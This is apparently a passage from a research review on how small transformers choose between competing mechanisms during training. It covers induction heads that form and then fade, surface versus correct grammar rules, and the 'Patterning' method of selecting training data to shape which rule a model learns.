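To check this, Singh and colleagues put the second-layer and output weights from the end of training into earlier versions of the model. In versions from after the circuit first formed, this made little difference to the model's answers. But freezing the embedding and first-layer weights partway through training kept the model's behaviour as it was at that point. The second half of an induction circuit can therefore remain in place after a model has stopped doing induction.

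### How the two strategies compete and cooperate

In-context learning formed more easily when the data also allowed constrained recall, because the strategies share the second layer. When the researchers redrew the labels for every sequence, so that only copying could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer from a model that had finished learning constrained recall.

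The paper describes the interaction with a toy model based on vectors. With single numbers in place of the vectors, its loss is

loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

Here a is the first-layer part of copying, d is the first-layer part of constrained recall, and b and c are the shared second layer. The last term penalizes having both a and d. With μ = α = 0.1, a finished copying circuit (a = b = c = 1, d = 0) has a loss of 0.1, while finished constrained recall (d = b = c = 1, a = 0) has a loss of zero.

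In the full toy model, *d* is a vector of 160 entries and *a* has only 20, so copying develops first. Copying leaves a loss of 0.1, which keeps *d* growing, and as *d* grows, the last term pushes *a* back to zero. If μ is zero, a finished copying circuit also has no loss, so the faster strategy stays.

This suggested that in-context learning would persist if copying were as accurate as constrained recall. In the original data, the query and the matching context image were usually different drawings of the same character, which made them harder to match. When both were the same drawing, in-context learning lasted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with eight labelled images per context. Words in a text normally recur as identical tokens, which may help preserve induction heads in language models, although neither paper tested this.

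*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the fading more broadly. In this account, the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, so a model that is gradually learning to memorise passes close to it. In the 2025 experiments, in-context learning likewise lies close to the path towards constrained recall. Both accounts imply that a model can generalise well halfway through training even if the general mechanism has no lasting advantage.

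The order of the data also mattered. Singh and colleagues first trained a model on sequences that only constrained recall could solve, then switched to the usual sequences, which copying could solve too. In-context learning appeared temporarily if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late. Constrained recall still gave the right answers on the new data, which left little error for another mechanism to reduce.

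### Grammar rules and unstable runs

Training can also stay unsettled for a long time. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on two English grammar tasks, each with a surface rule and a correct rule that give the same answer on every training example. The surface rules depend on word order, but not on fixed positions, and the study did not examine induction heads.

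One task was to turn a statement into a question. For "The dog that can't swim can run", the surface rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, giving "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The other task was to put a sentence into the present tense. There, the surface rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, and the correct rule makes it agree with the subject.

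Which rule the models learned depended on the centre-embedded sentences in their training data. In these sentences, a clause interrupts the main clause, as "that can't swim" does above. Qin and colleagues call data with more of these sentences more complex. Such sentences would have revealed the correct rule in the question task, so they appeared only in a side task where the model repeated a statement unchanged. Without them, none of the 50 models, each trained from a different random seed, learned the correct rule. When all the statements in the side task were centre-embedded, most models learned it.

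Training examples that don't show how to form a question therefore changed how the models formed questions. Qin and colleagues think this is because the interrupting clauses vary in length, so tracking the link between subject and verb through nearby words is inefficient. Varying the gaps in the copying task may weaken a positional shortcut in a similar way.

Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was stable and perfect in every run. On sentences where the two rules disagree, accuracy in many runs rose and fell throughout the 300,000 training steps. The researchers measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, 2,000 steps apart. Runs that were stable by this measure ended near 0% or 100%, so they had settled on one of the two rules. With some mixtures of simple and centre-embedded sentences, the same data led to the surface rule with some seeds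 and the correct rule with others.

The number of different sentence structures affected whether a model committed to any rule. With mostly centre-embedded statements, the results were:

| Different structures in the statements | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the models memorised the structures and could not handle new ones |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| 50 or more | Stable training, with the correct rule |

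Greater structural diversity did not always lead the models to learn the correct rule. When 99% of the statements were simple and the other 1% varied in structure, more variety in that 1% made the models settle on the surface rule. Diversity discouraged memorising, but the share of centre-embedded sentences determined which general rule the models learned instead.

Murty and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers can switch from the surface rule to the correct one long after they have mastered their training data. Qin and colleagues argue that this delayed switch happens only when some training examples favour one rule and some favour the other. Otherwise, the model learns one rule straight away. Longer training can thus replace a shortcut with a general rule, the opposite of what happened to in-context learning in the image task.

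### Choosing data to produce a mechanism

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to work backwards from a desired internal structure to the data that would produce it. They start with a set of measurements of the model, μ, and a set of weights on the training data, h. For small changes,

dμ = χ · dh

Each entry of the matrix χ is the rate at which one measurement changes as one kind of data gets more weight. The smallest change to the data weights that produces a chosen change dμ in the measurements is dh = χ⁺ · dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. For example, if one measurement responds to two kinds of data with strengths 2 and 1, the smallest change that raises it by 1 adds 0.4 to the weight of the first and 0.2 to the weight of the second, since 2 · 0.4 + 1 · 0.2 = 1.

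They first applied this to a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. In its matrix χ, one pattern linked the heads of the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair. They then multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four new models with each weight.

At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. A weight of 0 also affected how the model responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets, so the changes were not perfectly targeted.

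Şahin and colleagues had already weakened induction heads in a much larger model by ignoring the loss on repeated pairs, and they identified those pairs without such a matrix. The language-model experiment therefore supports the method but does not show that it is needed. A second task tested the method on a harder problem, where two rules fit the training data equally well.

In that task, a model had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right by counting brackets, and only the omitted strings could show whether it had learned nesting.

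Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, λ, to predict which rule a model learns. This quantity from statistical theory is low when many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Under Bayesian inference, if two solutions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by Δλ, the odds in favour of the one with the lower coefficient are roughly n^Δλ after n examples. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 100 to 1. Applying this to ordinary training assumes that gradient descent ends up with the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which is still a hypothesis.

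The researchers looked for examples that should raise λ for one rule more than for the other, generated more of them and trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings, such as "(())))" | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings, such as ")))(((((" | 50% |

The counting rule scores 0% on the omitted strings and the nesting rule scores 100%. Both rules reject all the added strings, so none of the new examples ruled out counting. The "almost nested" strings nevertheless led all 100 models to learn counting. As predicted, they raised λ for the nesting rule. The "almost equal" strings shifted the models towards nesting. They were expected to do this by raising λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more so for nesting.

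This is good evidence that harmless-looking additions to the data can determine which of two rules a model learns. Adding data can therefore also make a shortcut more common. But Wang and Murfet changed the data only at the start of training, so their results don't show whether the same additions would make a model abandon a rule it had already learned.

### Positional shortcuts after longer training

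Kawata and colleagues stopped training their three-layer models at 90% accuracy, so their results show which mechanism was ahead at that point, but not which would be ahead after longer training. Errors on up to a tenth of the sequences leave a good deal of loss to reduce, and the experiments on images and grammar suggest that further training could shift the balance in either direction. The result for one large gradient step per matrix doesn't show what longer training would do either.

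Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, could keep changing the balance even after a model fits its data. Kawata and colleagues set both the learning rate and the weight decay to 0.01, so decay shrank every weight by 0.01% per step. A weight that received no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps.

A rough calculation for their one-layer model suggests where this could lead. Suppose that the correct position needs a score of m on every training sequence. It gets a from the positional link for that length and b from the induction entry for that trigger. With K gap lengths and n triggers, and leaving out the cross terms, the smallest sum of squared weights comes from minimising Ka² + nb² with a + b = m. The solution is

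a = m · n/(K + n), b = m · K/(K + n)

With six gap lengths, the induction entry provides 6/7 of the score when there is one trigger but only 6/14 when there are eight, which makes the shortcut stronger. The general mechanism is stronger when there are more gap lengths than triggers, which is close to the condition after the first gradient steps. Longer training with weight decay might therefore not change which mechanism is stronger in this simple model, and it would not remove the shortcut completely. This calculation may not apply to a deeper network, which can share weights between lengths or between triggers.

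It is also unclear whether more varied data would help once a shortcut has formed. Kawata and colleagues did not try this. The closest test is the late switch in the image task, where in-context learning never appeared, but the established strategy still worked on the new data. Adding new lengths with two equal gaps would be similar, because the halfway rule would remain correct. Sequences with unequal gaps would be a stronger intervention, because the halfway rule would fail on them and its errors would push the model away from it.
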